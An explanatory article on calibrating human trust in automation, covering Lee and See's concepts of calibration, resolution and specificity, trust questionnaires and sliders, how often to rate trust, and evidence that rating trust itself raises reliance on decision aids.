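# Calibrating human trust in automation over repeated sessions: trust ratings, trust resolution and miscalibration

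## What is trust in automation, and what should it match?

Trust in automation is the attitude people hold towards a machine or a program that does part of their work. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, which includes autopilots, collision alarms and diagnostic software. Human factors psychologists, who study how people work with technical equipment, are interested in this trust largely because people sometimes go along with equipment that is failing and sometimes ignore equipment that would have helped them.

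An operator watching a coastal radar display has to classify each vessel as a threat or as harmless. A decision aid, meaning automation that gives a recommendation which a person may accept or reject, proposes a label for every vessel. Over a long run of vessels, the label is right 80% of the time. Before we can say what it means for the operator to trust the aid "about 80%", which seems the natural level, we need to say what kind of thing trust is, what it has to match, and over which vessels.

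### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. Here the agent is the aid. The situation is uncertain because the radar picture does not establish what a vessel is, and the operator is vulnerable because a wrong label can do harm. An operator who could easily inspect every vessel up close would not depend on the aid, so trust would not matter.

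Other definitions treat trust as an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about organisations, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, defines it as the extent to which a user is willing to act on a computer-based tool's recommendations. Some authors go further and identify trust with the act of putting oneself at risk.

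Lee and See sort out the disagreement with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The operator believes, from training and experience, that the aid usually labels vessels correctly. That belief leads to trust, an attitude that involves feeling as well as judgement. Trust inclines the operator to accept the aid's next label, which is the intention, and the operator then accepts it or does not. Acting on what the automation does or recommends is called reliance, or dependence in some studies.

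Separating the attitude from the act matters because factors other than trust also affect whether an operator relies on the aid. An operator who trusts the aid may have no time to consult it when ten vessels appear at once, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload can also increase reliance. Someone with three other jobs to do may accept labels they would normally check, without trusting the aid any more than before. Perceived risk also affects the decision.

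Lee and See emphasize self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the automation. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence and high trust tend to use the automation. Two operators who trust the vessel aid equally may therefore use it differently, because one thinks they can read a radar display and the other does not. Self-confidence may be inaccurate, and Lee and See cite work by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

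For these reasons, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, so an observer who knows one cannot be sure of the other. Kelly and colleagues describe trust as an intervening variable, an internal state that comes between what happens to a person and what the person does. Researchers have to infer it from behaviour or ask people about it.

### What trust rests on

People can trust automation to the same degree for different reasons. Lee and See group these reasons into three categories, which Lee and Moray proposed in 1992.

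Performance covers what the automation does, including its past record, reliability and predictability. An operator who has seen the aid label several hundred vessels, and later learned which labels were right, has trust based on performance. Process covers how the automation works. An operator who knows that the aid compares a vessel's speed and course with known shipping patterns can judge whether that method suits the present case, even one of a new kind. Purpose covers why the designers built the automation and whether the present use falls within their intent. If they developed the aid for open water, the operator has reason to trust it less in a crowded harbour.

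According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile, and trust that rests on several is more stable. People also infer one from another. For example, they may take a run of correct labels as evidence that the method is sound, and a sound method as a reason to expect correct labels in future. Trust probably suffers when what they then observe doesn't match these inferences. The distinction matters for calibration because only performance is easy to express as a percentage, while a person's trust may depend just as much on what they read in the instruction manual.

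### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper, gave the failures of reliance the names that the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. (They added a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the people who will have to work with the result.)

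Lee and See's example of misuse is pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Their example of disuse comes from Shoshana Zuboff's field studies of paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. They also quote an operator from Zuboff's book who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable at a distance from those signs. Operators may therefore reject automation even when it has not failed.

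People can make errors by relying on automation without misusing it. Suppose the radar operator, working alone, would classify 70% of vessels correctly and cannot tell which of the aid's labels are wrong. The best policy is to accept every label, even though the operator will then be wrong about one vessel in five. Kelly and colleagues report that Neville Moray reanalysed a well-known study of "complacent" monitoring and concluded that its participants had most probably behaved optimally. It is rational to check a very reliable system less often, and even someone who checks it at the best possible rate will miss some faults. A missed fault is therefore weak evidence of misuse unless we also know how often the person should have checked.

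By the same reasoning, an operator whose trust in an aid is accurate can still rely on it when they shouldn't. Suppose an operator would label 90% of vessels correctly alone and correctly judges the aid to be right 80% of the time. By accepting all the aid's labels, the operator gets ten fewer vessels right in every hundred. Appropriate reliance depends on the aid's capability relative to the operator's own, so errors in self-confidence can do as much harm as errors in trust.

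### The diagram of trust against capability

Lee and See's best-known figure plots trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability, which they also label trustworthiness, on the horizontal axis. Trust matches capability along a diagonal line that rises from the corner where both are low. They call the correspondence between trust and capability calibration, so trust on the line is calibrated.

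Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where a person trusts the automation more than its capability warrants, which may lead to misuse. Points below it represent trust that is lower than the capability warrants, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See call this "distrust", but "undertrust" is less likely to mislead, since low trust in a bad aid is not an error. Kelly and colleagues, who relate trust to reliability in a similar figure, treat correct distrust of an unreliable system as a separate case. Lee and See therefore first advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

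If the operator's trust in the vessel aid is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, it seems to lie on the diagonal. Trust of 95 would lie above the diagonal, and trust of 50 below it. These placements assume that 80 on the trust scale means the same as 80% correct, which isn't guaranteed. The diagram has no units on either axis, so anyone who wants to measure calibration has to decide how to convert between trust ratings and percent correct.

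The figure also illustrates resolution, which Lee and See define as how precisely a judgement of trust differentiates levels of capability. Suppose the aid goes through several software versions in a year, with reliabilities from 60% to 95%, and the operator's trust stays between 75 and 82. Resolution is then poor, because a wide range of capability (the horizontal axis) maps onto a narrow range of trust (the vertical axis). With good resolution, the two ranges are equally wide.

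The operator in this example may look well calibrated on average, because the middle of the trust band is close to the middle of the reliability range, but they overtrust the 60% version and undertrust the 95% version. An operator whose trust ran from 40 to 75 over the same versions would have good resolution but poor calibration, because they would tell the versions apart well but trust each one 20 points too little. This is presumably easier to correct, since raising trust by the same 20 points for every version would fix it.

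When people report how much they trust each recommendation, "resolution" can also mean how well their trust separates correct recommendations from wrong ones. An operator could notice that a new software version is better than the old one (resolution of capability levels) and still have no idea which of its recommendations to doubt.

### Functional and temporal specificity

So far this section has assumed that the aid has one capability at a time and the operator one level of trust, but real equipment is rarely so uniform. Lee and See define specificity as the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or aspect of the automation, and they distinguish between functional and temporal specificity.

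Functional specificity is the degree to which an operator's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. Suppose the vessel aid also tracks each vessel's position, almost without error, while its labels are right 80% of the time. An operator with high functional specificity trusts the tracking nearly completely and the labels less. An operator with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole system, which will be too low for the tracking, too high for the labels, or both. People do seem capable of some specificity. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Kelly and colleagues add that, in the same line of research by Muir and Moray, distrust could spread between two functions of a single physical component. A bad pump display lowered trust in the pump's control system,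 even though the control system worked well.

Trust has high temporal specificity when it reflects moment-to-moment fluctuations in capability, and low temporal specificity when it reflects only long-term change. If fog interferes with the sensors for an hour, trust with high temporal specificity drops for that hour and recovers when the fog clears, while trust with low temporal specificity hardly changes. Lee and See include both the adjustment that follows an observed failure and the adjustment that should follow a change in the situation, before anything has gone wrong. An operator who starts to doubt the aid in fog only after seeing three bad labels has made the first adjustment but not the second.

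Temporal specificity is easy to confuse with resolution. An operator may lower trust by the right amount after a month of bad weather, which is good resolution, but not react to a single foggy hour, which is poor temporal specificity.

### What one reliability figure can hide

A decision aid's reliability is the proportion of cases in a stated set for which it is correct. As Kelly and colleagues point out, reliability is a property of the automation, while trust is a property of the human. Reliability is usually the most convenient stand-in for capability, but it can be misleading.

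An aid that sorts vessels into threats and harmless traffic can miss a threat by labeling it harmless, or raise a false alarm by labeling a harmless vessel a threat. Kelly and colleagues also distinguish nuisance alerts in air traffic control, which are technically correct but useless because the controller has already dealt with the situation. In one hypothetical case, 20 of 100 vessels are threats, and three aids each label 80 of the 100 correctly.

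| | Threats caught | Harmless vessels cleared | "Threat" labels that are right | "Harmless" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | none given | 80 of 100 |
| Aid B | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 32 | 64 of 68 |
| Aid C | 20 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 20 of 40 | 60 of 60 |

Aid A labels everything harmless, so it is worthless. Aid C never misses a threat, but half its alarms are false. An operator whose trust in aid C is 80 whatever it reports trusts its alarms too much and its all-clears too little, even though 80 matches the aid's overall accuracy.

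The mix of cases also affects how often an aid's warnings are right. Suppose aid B worked in quieter waters, where only 5 vessels in 100 are threats, and still caught four fifths of the threats and cleared four fifths of the harmless vessels. It would remain 80% reliable, but for every 100 vessels it would catch 4 threats and raise 19 false alarms, so only 4 of its 23 "threat" labels would be right. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to this effect. People commonly neglect alarms that go off falsely, and alarms often do so because whoever set the balance between false alarms and omissions didn't account for how rare the condition was.

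Misses and false alarms also matter for different decisions. Lee and See adopt Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is holding back as long as the automation indicates that all is normal. Both count as reliance in the broader sense of the word. False alarms are a reason to doubt an aid's warnings, while misses are a reason to doubt that all is normal when it gives no warning.

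An average can also hide differences in difficulty. Suppose that 50 of 100 vessels are close and in clear view, and the other 50 are distant or partly hidden. The aid might label 48 of the first group correctly but only 32 of the second. Its overall accuracy is then 80%, but the operator does best to trust it at 96% for the first group and 64% for the second. How much the operator gains from this depends on whether they can tell which cases are hard for the aid, and those may not be the ones that look hard to a person.

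Some people calibrate their trust in automation without using reliability percentages. Kelly and colleagues describe the Short-Term Conflict Alert, a system that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close. Controllers came to accept and rely on it despite its known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust automation as long as they understand its limitations and can see the benefit of using it. They also note that the reports evaluating the system never used the word "trust"; evaluators asked about operational acceptability, nuisance alerts and training.

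### Where the concepts came from

According to Kelly and colleagues, empirical research on trust in automation began with Muir's doctoral work in Moray's group at Toronto. In 1987, Muir treated trust in a decision aid as something to calibrate, and based the model on Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's theory of close personal relationships. In that theory, trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order, but Muir and Moray later found that the order could be reversed, with faith important at the start. Lee and See suggest this happens because new users have usually read what a system is for before they see it work, so their trust rests first on its purpose. They therefore treat the three bases as kinds of information rather than stages.

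Lee and Moray added self-confidence to the account of trust, and in 1994 described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capability. In their 2004 review, Lee and See combined calibration, resolution and specificity into one scheme, crediting resolution to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998). Researchers still use the scheme. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) found that a quarter of the articles in its core dataset cite Lee and See, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) restates the three concepts for programmers who work with AI tools.

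Researchers do not fully agree on the vocabulary. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single accepted definition of appropriate trust, and frequent confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance. This confusion goes back at least to 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration as the relation between user reliance and system reliability, which leaves out the user's attitude. By that definition, the operator who trusts the vessel aid but never has time to consult it would count as badly calibrated.

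## How is trust rated during a task, and does the rating change the behaviour?

An operator can trust an aid without using it, or use it without much trust, so researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. They can use a long questionnaire or a single slider, and they can ask once or after every decision. These choices affect what researchers can learn from the ratings. There is also some evidence that people rely on an aid more when researchers keep asking how much they trust it.

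### The 12-item questionnaire

One of the most widely used trust questionnaires is the 12-item scale from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). They built it for the US Air Force by studying the words people associate with trust, whereas earlier researchers had mostly taken their questions from theories of trust.

Jian and colleagues began with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked the words related to trust and wrote their own descriptions of trust, from which the researchers took more words. The researchers dropped words that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous, then asked 120 people to rate how closely each of the remaining 96 related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people each judged the similarity of all 435 possible pairs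 of 30 of these words. Ten of these people did so with automated systems in mind. The researchers used cluster analysis to group the words judged similar, and based the 12 items on those groups.

People answer each item by marking a line from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The seven favourable items are "I can trust the system", "The system is dependable", "I am familiar with the system" and four about confidence, security, integrity and reliability. The five unfavourable items concern whether the system is "deceptive", whether it acts in "an underhanded manner", whether its actions will do harm, and whether the person is "wary" or "suspicious" of it. Some of these words describe people better than machines, presumably because they came from people's ideas about trust and not from experience with a particular machine. Jian and colleagues said that the scale still needed validation and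 suggested testing whether scores and reliance fall together when a system gets worse.

To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the five unfavourable items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and add up all 12 answers. This assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues defended the assumption with a correlation of about −0.95 between how strongly people linked words to trust and how strongly they linked them to distrust. But this is a finding about vocabulary, since people who know that "honesty" belongs with trust and "cheat" with distrust would produce the same correlation whatever they felt about any machine.

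When people rated actual machines, their answers fell into two related groups, one for trust and one for distrust. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, found this in 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army experiments, in which people identified targets and supervised a vehicle together with an autonomous agent. Spain and colleagues had reached the same result in 2008 with 60 students, and Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, also found two constructs. Some of the separation may come from the questionnaire's layout, since all five distrust items are negatively worded and appear at the top of the page. Even so, it seems safer to report two scores than one combined score, which reverses the distrust answers.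 If an operator's seven trust answers each rise by one point between sessions and the five distrust answers rise by seven points in total, the combined score does not change.

The familiarity item causes a separate problem when people fill in the questionnaire repeatedly, because they become familiar with an aid just by using it. An operator whose familiarity rating rose from 1 to 7 over several sessions would gain half a point of average "trust", even if every other answer stayed the same. Wright and colleagues found that the item fitted poorly with the others and was a candidate for removal.

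Removing the item also has a drawback, because altering the questionnaire can undo whatever validation it had. Researchers often make such alterations, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) examines the problem. A three-item version, which is much easier to repeat, now has its own validation studies.

### Trust, forecasts and intentions

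A twelve-item questionnaire is too long to answer after every decision. In Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand, each from 0 to 10. The two ratings are more useful together because an operator who rates their trust at 7 may still prefer manual control if they rate their self-confidence at 9.

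Many recent experiments use a slider, also called a visual analogue scale, which is a line with a label at each end that people can mark at any point. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people memorise images and then pick out the ones they had seen, across 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose an image, received a recommendation from a decision aid, chose again, and then rated their trust with a slider. A slider can record very small changes, but people's trust may not be that finely graded, and the difference between 73 and 75 may come from an imprecise mouse movement.

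The wording of a single question matters more than the number of points on its scale. Suppose the radar operator from the previous section agrees strongly with "I can trust the system". The answer may reflect the aid's record, an understanding of how it works, confidence in its makers, or a general feeling of ease, and no later event could prove the answer wrong.

Researchers can ask the operator for the probability that the aid's next label will be correct, then check this forecast against how often the aid is right. If the operator says 80% on a hundred occasions and the aid is right on 60 of them, the forecasts were too high. A probability also has the same unit as reliability, whereas a trust rating of 6 out of 7 does not.

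A forecast, however, measures a belief about performance, while trust, as Lee and See define it, is an attitude that also involves vulnerability. An operator might give the aid a 95% chance of being right in both a training exercise and a real patrol, yet trust it less on the patrol, where a wrong label could get people killed. Researchers who collect only forecasts would miss this difference. If they collect only trust ratings, they will struggle to tell whether low trust comes from a mistaken belief about the aid or a sensible concern about the stakes.

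What a forecast measures also depends on when in the trial the operator is asked for it. Before the label appears, the forecast shows what the operator believes about the aid in general, or in the present conditions. After the label appears but before the operator learns the truth, it shows whether they can tell good labels from bad ones. That later forecast also reflects the operator's own opinion of the vessel, since someone fairly sure that a vessel is harmless will doubt a "threat" label from any aid. Once the operator knows whether the label was right, only a question about later labels makes sense.

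Some researchers ask about intentions instead. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, asked people how likely they were, from 0 to 100, to delegate a decision to an AI system, and used the answers to measure trust. In Lee and See's scheme, an intention is one step closer to behaviour than trust is. An operator who trusts a system could still refuse to delegate to it because regulations forbid it.

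Kohn and colleagues (2021) reviewed the measures in use in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* and concluded that researchers trying to measure trust often capture something related instead, such as how trustworthy the machine seems or what people do with it. They also found that newcomers tend to write their own questions without validating them. A home-made slider labelled "trust" may be adequate for tracking changes within one experiment, but its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

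### How often to ask

Asking operators to rate their trust once, after the task, takes the least effort. Suppose three operators each work through 100 vessels with the same aid and finish with a trust rating of 70.

| | After 25 vessels | After 50 | After 75 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Operator B | 95 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Operator C | 80 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

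Operator B may have trusted the aid far too much for half the task, and operator C nearly gave up on it before trusting it again. Researchers who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that all three operators felt the same about the aid. If the aid failed badly around the 40th vessel, they would also miss that C reacted and A did not.

The final rating isn't an average of the earlier ones either. Operator C's four ratings average 57.5. People asked to look back over an hour's work have to reconstruct how they felt, and recent events may well count for more than early ones. Kohn and colleagues note more generally that trust is fluid and that infrequent ratings on a fixed scale suit it badly.

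Adding one trust rating before the task takes little effort, and without it researchers can't tell whether an operator who ends at 70 learned to trust the aid or already trusted it at the start. A rating from someone who has never seen the aid work mostly measures their general inclination to trust. Kohn and colleagues describe research by Merritt and Ilgen in which this inclination mattered less as people gained experience with a particular machine.

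Ratings after each block suit experiments in which the researchers change something between blocks. If the aid is 90% reliable for the first 50 vessels and 60% reliable for the next 50, a rating after each block can show whether trust moved in the right direction. It can't show how long the operator took to notice. The six Army experiments had schedules roughly like this, with between 2 and 22 questionnaires per person. (The researchers speak of a rating after each "trial", but their trials were whole runs through a simulated environment, which makes them closer to blocks.)

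A rating every ten vessels shows roughly how trust rises or falls over the task, with ten short interruptions per hundred vessels. These ratings mostly miss the effects of single events. If the aid mislabels the 12th vessel, trust might drop by 15 points and then regain 12 over the next eight correct labels. The rating after the 20th vessel would then be only 3 points lower than the one after the 10th, and researchers could not tell what caused the drop or that it had been larger.

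Researchers can tie a change in trust to a particular success or failure only if participants rate their trust after every trial. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the ratings after trials 16 and 17 measures how much the participant adjusted their trust in response to what happened in trial 17.

Frequent ratings take time and attention. If a slider takes five seconds, 40 ratings take a little over three minutes, which is tolerable. If the 12-item questionnaire takes half a minute, 40 of them take 20 minutes. The interruption is probably a bigger problem than the time, because an operator who is rating trust isn't watching the radar. A laboratory task can be paused, but an air traffic controller could hardly stop after each alert to move a slider, so studies with the most frequent ratings tend to use the least realistic tasks.

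### Defaults and careless answers

The starting position of a trust slider can affect the ratings. If the handle starts in the middle of a 0–100 scale and the participant presses "continue" without moving it, the computer records a 50, and researchers can't tell whether the participant meant it. If the handle starts at the participant's previous answer, leaving it there is the easiest response, which will make trust look steadier than it is. In both cases, the starting position may draw answers towards it even when people move the handle. Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding the handle until the participant clicks on the line, and by recording how long each answer took.

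People who rate the same thing many times may also stop thinking about their answers. The 12-item questionnaire offers some protection because it includes both favourable and unfavourable items, so someone who marks 6 for every item has called the system both very reliable and very deceptive. After reverse scoring, however, these answers average about 4.3, which is an ordinary score, so researchers will miss the contradiction unless they look at the individual answers.

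Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires that were incomplete, had the same answer to all 12 items, had largely matching answers to the favourable and unfavourable items, or were finished in under six seconds or suspiciously faster than average. They dropped 101 of 604 questionnaires. Of these, 95 came from the one experiment that gave the questionnaire 22 times, where they made up almost a third of the entries.

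The evidence that the 22 repetitions caused the problem is weaker than it looks, because that experiment was also the only one in which the researchers' own confederates stood in for missing participants, and the 95 include the confederates' entries. In another of the experiments, the researchers gave the questionnaire 17 times and lost only 2 of 111 entries. Frequent repetition therefore doesn't always produce careless answers, though it gives people more opportunities for them.

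When trust is rated on a single slider, researchers can't spot careless answers by looking for contradictions between items. Fifteen ratings of 75 in a row could come from an operator whose trust is stable or from one who has stopped reading the question. Checking whether the rating changes after an obvious failure helps to tell them apart. But some attentive people will still rate their trust at 75 after one failure, so if researchers exclude everyone whose ratings don't change, they will exaggerate how responsive trust is.

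### What arithmetic the ratings allow

Whether it makes sense to add or divide trust ratings depends on their level of measurement. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in what is measured. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another.

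Wei, Bolton and Humphrey studied which level of measurement applies to trust in automation. They concluded that trust is ordinal, that researchers can usually treat it as interval, and that it is unlikely to be ratio.

Researchers can always say that an operator's trust rose or fell, and use medians and rank correlations. Usually they can also average ratings, subtract one from another and fit ordinary regressions, so they can say that a 20-point fall in one group was twice as large as a 10-point fall in another. They shouldn't say that an operator who went from 40 to 80 trusts the aid twice as much, or that one who went from 80 to 60 lost a quarter of their trust. Those claims need a true zero, and it is unclear what zero trust would be, or whether active distrust lies below it.

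On a scale from 0 to 100, an operator who has already rated the aid at 98 can raise the rating by only two points, however well the aid performs, but can lower it by 98. If researchers find that failures move ratings more than successes do, they need to check that the difference isn't just due to a lack of room at the top of the scale.

Even if a trust scale has equal intervals for one person, that person's 70 may not mean the same level of trust as someone else's. Humr and Canan cite a stricter view, that trust has no absolute measure and researchers can measure only changes in it. This favours repeated ratings, which let researchers compare each operator's rating with the one the same operator gave an hour earlier.

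To subtract self-confidence ratings from trust ratings, researchers must assume that a 7 means the same amount on both scales. This problem is worse when they compare a trust rating with a percentage of correct labels, which any numerical measure of calibration requires.

### Measures that don't involve asking

Kohn and colleagues sort measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiology. Behavioural measures record reliance by counting how often the operator accepts a label, changes an answer to match it, or opens the raw sensor data to check it. When people choose both before and after seeing a recommendation, as in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, researchers can count how often it changed their choice. Collecting these data doesn't interrupt the participant, but reliance can change for reasons unrelated to trust, such as workload.

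Physiological measures include skin conductance and eye movements. Eye tracking suits repeated measurement because it is continuous and the operator can largely forget about it. An operator who looks back at the raw radar picture after every label may be checking the aid, and may stop looking back after coming to trust it. But people also look longer at vessels that are hard to classify, and, as Moray argued about monitoring, a sensible operator checks a reliable system less often. Researchers generally have to compare glance patterns with ratings to interpret them, so the problems of ratings remain.

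Self-reports are the most direct way to measure an attitude, provided they change when the attitude does. If ratings don't change after researchers make an aid worse, the participants may not have noticed, or the questions may concern some other aspect of trust. Kohn and colleagues give this as one reason results in the field can fail to replicate. The concern is greater for newer kinds of automation. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses it for teams of people and autonomous agents, since existing surveys, designed for human colleagues or simpler automation, may miss what is particular to such teams.

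### Torner's experiment

All of this assumes that a rating measures trust without changing it. Linus Torner tested part of that assumption at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. In *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance* (2023), 118 participants identified drones in images with the help of automated decision aids. Torner varied how often they rated their trust during the task, how reliable the aid was, and how motivated the participants were.

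Rating their trust during the task made participants rely more on the aid and report more trust when they looked back at the end. It had no detectable effect on response time.

This result is a problem for studies that use trust ratings to explain behaviour. Suppose people who report high trust after every trial also accept most of the aid's recommendations. If the questions themselves raise reliance, people with the same trust would accept fewer recommendations in ordinary work, where nobody asks for ratings. The effect on the final ratings also means that end-of-task scores from an experiment with 40 earlier ratings aren't strictly comparable with scores from an experiment that had none.

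Comparisons within an experiment are more robust. If two groups rate their trust equally often and one has a better aid, the ratings may raise reliance by about the same amount in both groups, so the difference between them would not change much. It would change if the ratings had a stronger effect with one aid than with the other. This is plausible because a question about trust might well affect people differently when they have just seen the aid make a mistake.

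More reliance may improve or harm performance, depending on how the aid's accuracy compares with the operator's. Torner suggests that intermediate ratings might be suitable for calibrating reliance, but not for research that aims to measure trust without influencing what people do. The warning about research follows directly from the result. The suggestion about calibration needs more support, because calibrating reliance means raising it when the aid is accurate enough to justify it and lowering it when it isn't, and the result was only an overall increase.

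This is one laboratory experiment with one kind of task, and it does not show whether the effect would grow or wear off over several sessions. A question about trust may make an operator think about the aid in a new way on the first day, but by the fifth day the operator may answer it without thinking.

### Why would a rating raise reliance?

Psychologists use the term "measurement reactivity" for changes caused by the act of measuring. They have found it with confidence ratings, where asking people how sure they are of an answer can change how they go about the task. Several of the explanations for this effect would also apply to trust ratings.

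The simplest explanation for why rating trust might change behaviour is that the question draws an operator's attention back to the aid, which they may half forget while busy with the radar picture. If so, almost any question about the aid would have the same effect, even one about the colour of its labels.

Another possibility is that people try to act consistently with their ratings. An operator who has just rated their trust at 75 may feel some pressure to accept the next label. If so, giving a rating should raise reliance mainly among people who rate their trust high, and lower it among people who rate it low.

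Rating trust might also lead operators to review the evidence, because they have to think back over the aid's performance to answer. They may then realise that the aid has been right more often than it seemed. If ratings work this way, they should increase reliance on good aids and reduce it on bad ones. Ratings would be most useful for calibration if this explanation is correct.

Participants may also guess what the researchers want. Someone who is asked about trust 40 times will probably realise that the experiment is about trust, and may think that cooperating means showing trust.

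Humr and Canan's experiment bears on the more radical idea that people often have no definite attitude until someone asks for a judgement, and that making the judgement partly creates the attitude. They recruited 192 people, 149 from an online labour market and 43 from a graduate school for military officers. Participants acted as imagery analysts and saw 21 pictures with annotations that supposedly came from AI systems. One group had to agree or disagree with each annotation, and the other only had to acknowledge it. After a delay of 5 to 35 seconds, both groups rated how likely they were to delegate the decision to AI.

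The people who had first agreed or disagreed reported more willingness to delegate. The effect doesn't seem to require an accurate aid, since the annotations were correct only 48% of the time, though participants did not know this. The effect also did not fade steadily as the delay grew. By Humr and Canan's measure, the two groups differed most after delays of 5 and 25 seconds.

That measure uses the law of total probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the first group agree with an annotation and 60% of those then choose to delegate, while 30% disagree and 20% of those do. The overall delegation rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, or 48%. If people in the other group silently form the same opinions, and if stating an opinion changes nothing, they should delegate at the same rate. Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate, and found that the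 two groups' rates differed at most of the delays.

They model the result with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which a measurement can create a definite state where there was none. The data don't require this, because any account in which stating an opinion changes later opinions, including ordinary accounts based on attention and consistency, also predicts that the two rates will differ. The experiment does show that reactivity can occur without a trust rating, since the first group judged individual annotations and never rated their trust in the system. But it measured only stated willingness to delegate, which had no consequences for the participants, so it is weaker evidence about reliance than Torner's.

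Torner found no change in average response time, which is weak evidence against the explanations that ratings made people deliberate longer over each image or accept recommendations without looking. It is weak because an average can hide opposite effects in different people. The finding doesn't help choose between reminders and consistency, since either could raise reliance without changing how long a decision takes.

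### An unrated comparison group

Researchers usually address reactivity by randomly assigning participants either to rate their trust during the task or to give no ratings. Both groups see the same vessels with the same labels in the same order, and the researchers compare how they use the aid. If both groups rely on it about equally, the ratings probably had little effect on reliance, provided that the groups are large enough to reveal a difference that would matter.

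A study with only two groups can't separate the effect of rating trust from the effect of stopping every few seconds. Adding a third group that answers an equally long question about something else, such as the brightness of the display, can separate them. Comparing this group with the uninterrupted one shows the effect of the interruption, and comparing it with the trust raters shows the effect of the question's subject. Humr and Canan's acknowledgement group served a similar purpose, since its members had to respond to each annotation but not judge it.

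Comparing the groups separately on correct and wrong recommendations can show whether rating trust makes people more accepting or more discerning. Suppose the group that gives no ratings accepts 80% of correct labels and 50% of wrong ones. If the raters accept 90% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones, the ratings have made them more accepting of both. If the raters instead accept 90% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones, the ratings have made them more discerning, which would support the idea that a rating prompts people to review the evidence.

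Researchers can use an unrated group to measure how ratings change reliance, but they cannot know how much its members trusted the automation at the 30th vessel, because the members were not asked. Researchers can partly solve this problem by asking each participant only once during the task, at a randomly chosen vessel, and combining the answers into a curve for the whole group. No rating in the curve can then have been affected by an earlier one. The method needs many participants, since 40 points with 30 ratings each would require 1,200 people, and it cannot track one person's trust over time, which is the main strength of repeated ratings.

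## How are calibration and resolution of trust calculated?

The simplest measure of calibration is the difference between a person's trust and the automation's reliability. To calculate it, researchers have to convert trust ratings into percentages, and the conversion they choose can determine whether they find overtrust or undertrust.

### Converting ratings into percentages

Suppose the radar operator rates their trust in the vessel aid at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the aid labels 80% of vessels correctly. Whether the operator undertrusts or overtrusts the aid depends on how the rating is converted to a percentage. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, so the operator seems to undertrust the aid by 9 points. But the scale starts at 1, and 5 is two thirds of the way from the bottom to the top, which gives 67% and undertrust of 13 points. A researcher might also argue that the bottom of the scale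 should correspond to 50%, because an aid that chose between two labels by tossing a coin would be right half the time and deserve no trust. A 5 then corresponds to 83%, and the operator slightly overtrusts the aid.

All three conversions assume that each step on the scale represents the same amount of trust and that the top means 100% reliable. An operator who gives a 7 to any aid good enough for the job doesn't use the scale this way. A slider from 0 to 100 has the same problem, though less obviously, because the numbers look like percentages.

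Some methods don't require a conversion, but they provide less information about calibration. Researchers can standardise trust ratings and reliability by expressing each value as its distance from the average for that measure, in standard deviations. Both averages are then zero, so a group that overtrusts every aid by 20 points looks the same as a perfectly calibrated group. Researchers can also test only whether trust rises with reliability, which requires no common unit but can't show whether trust is too high or too low.

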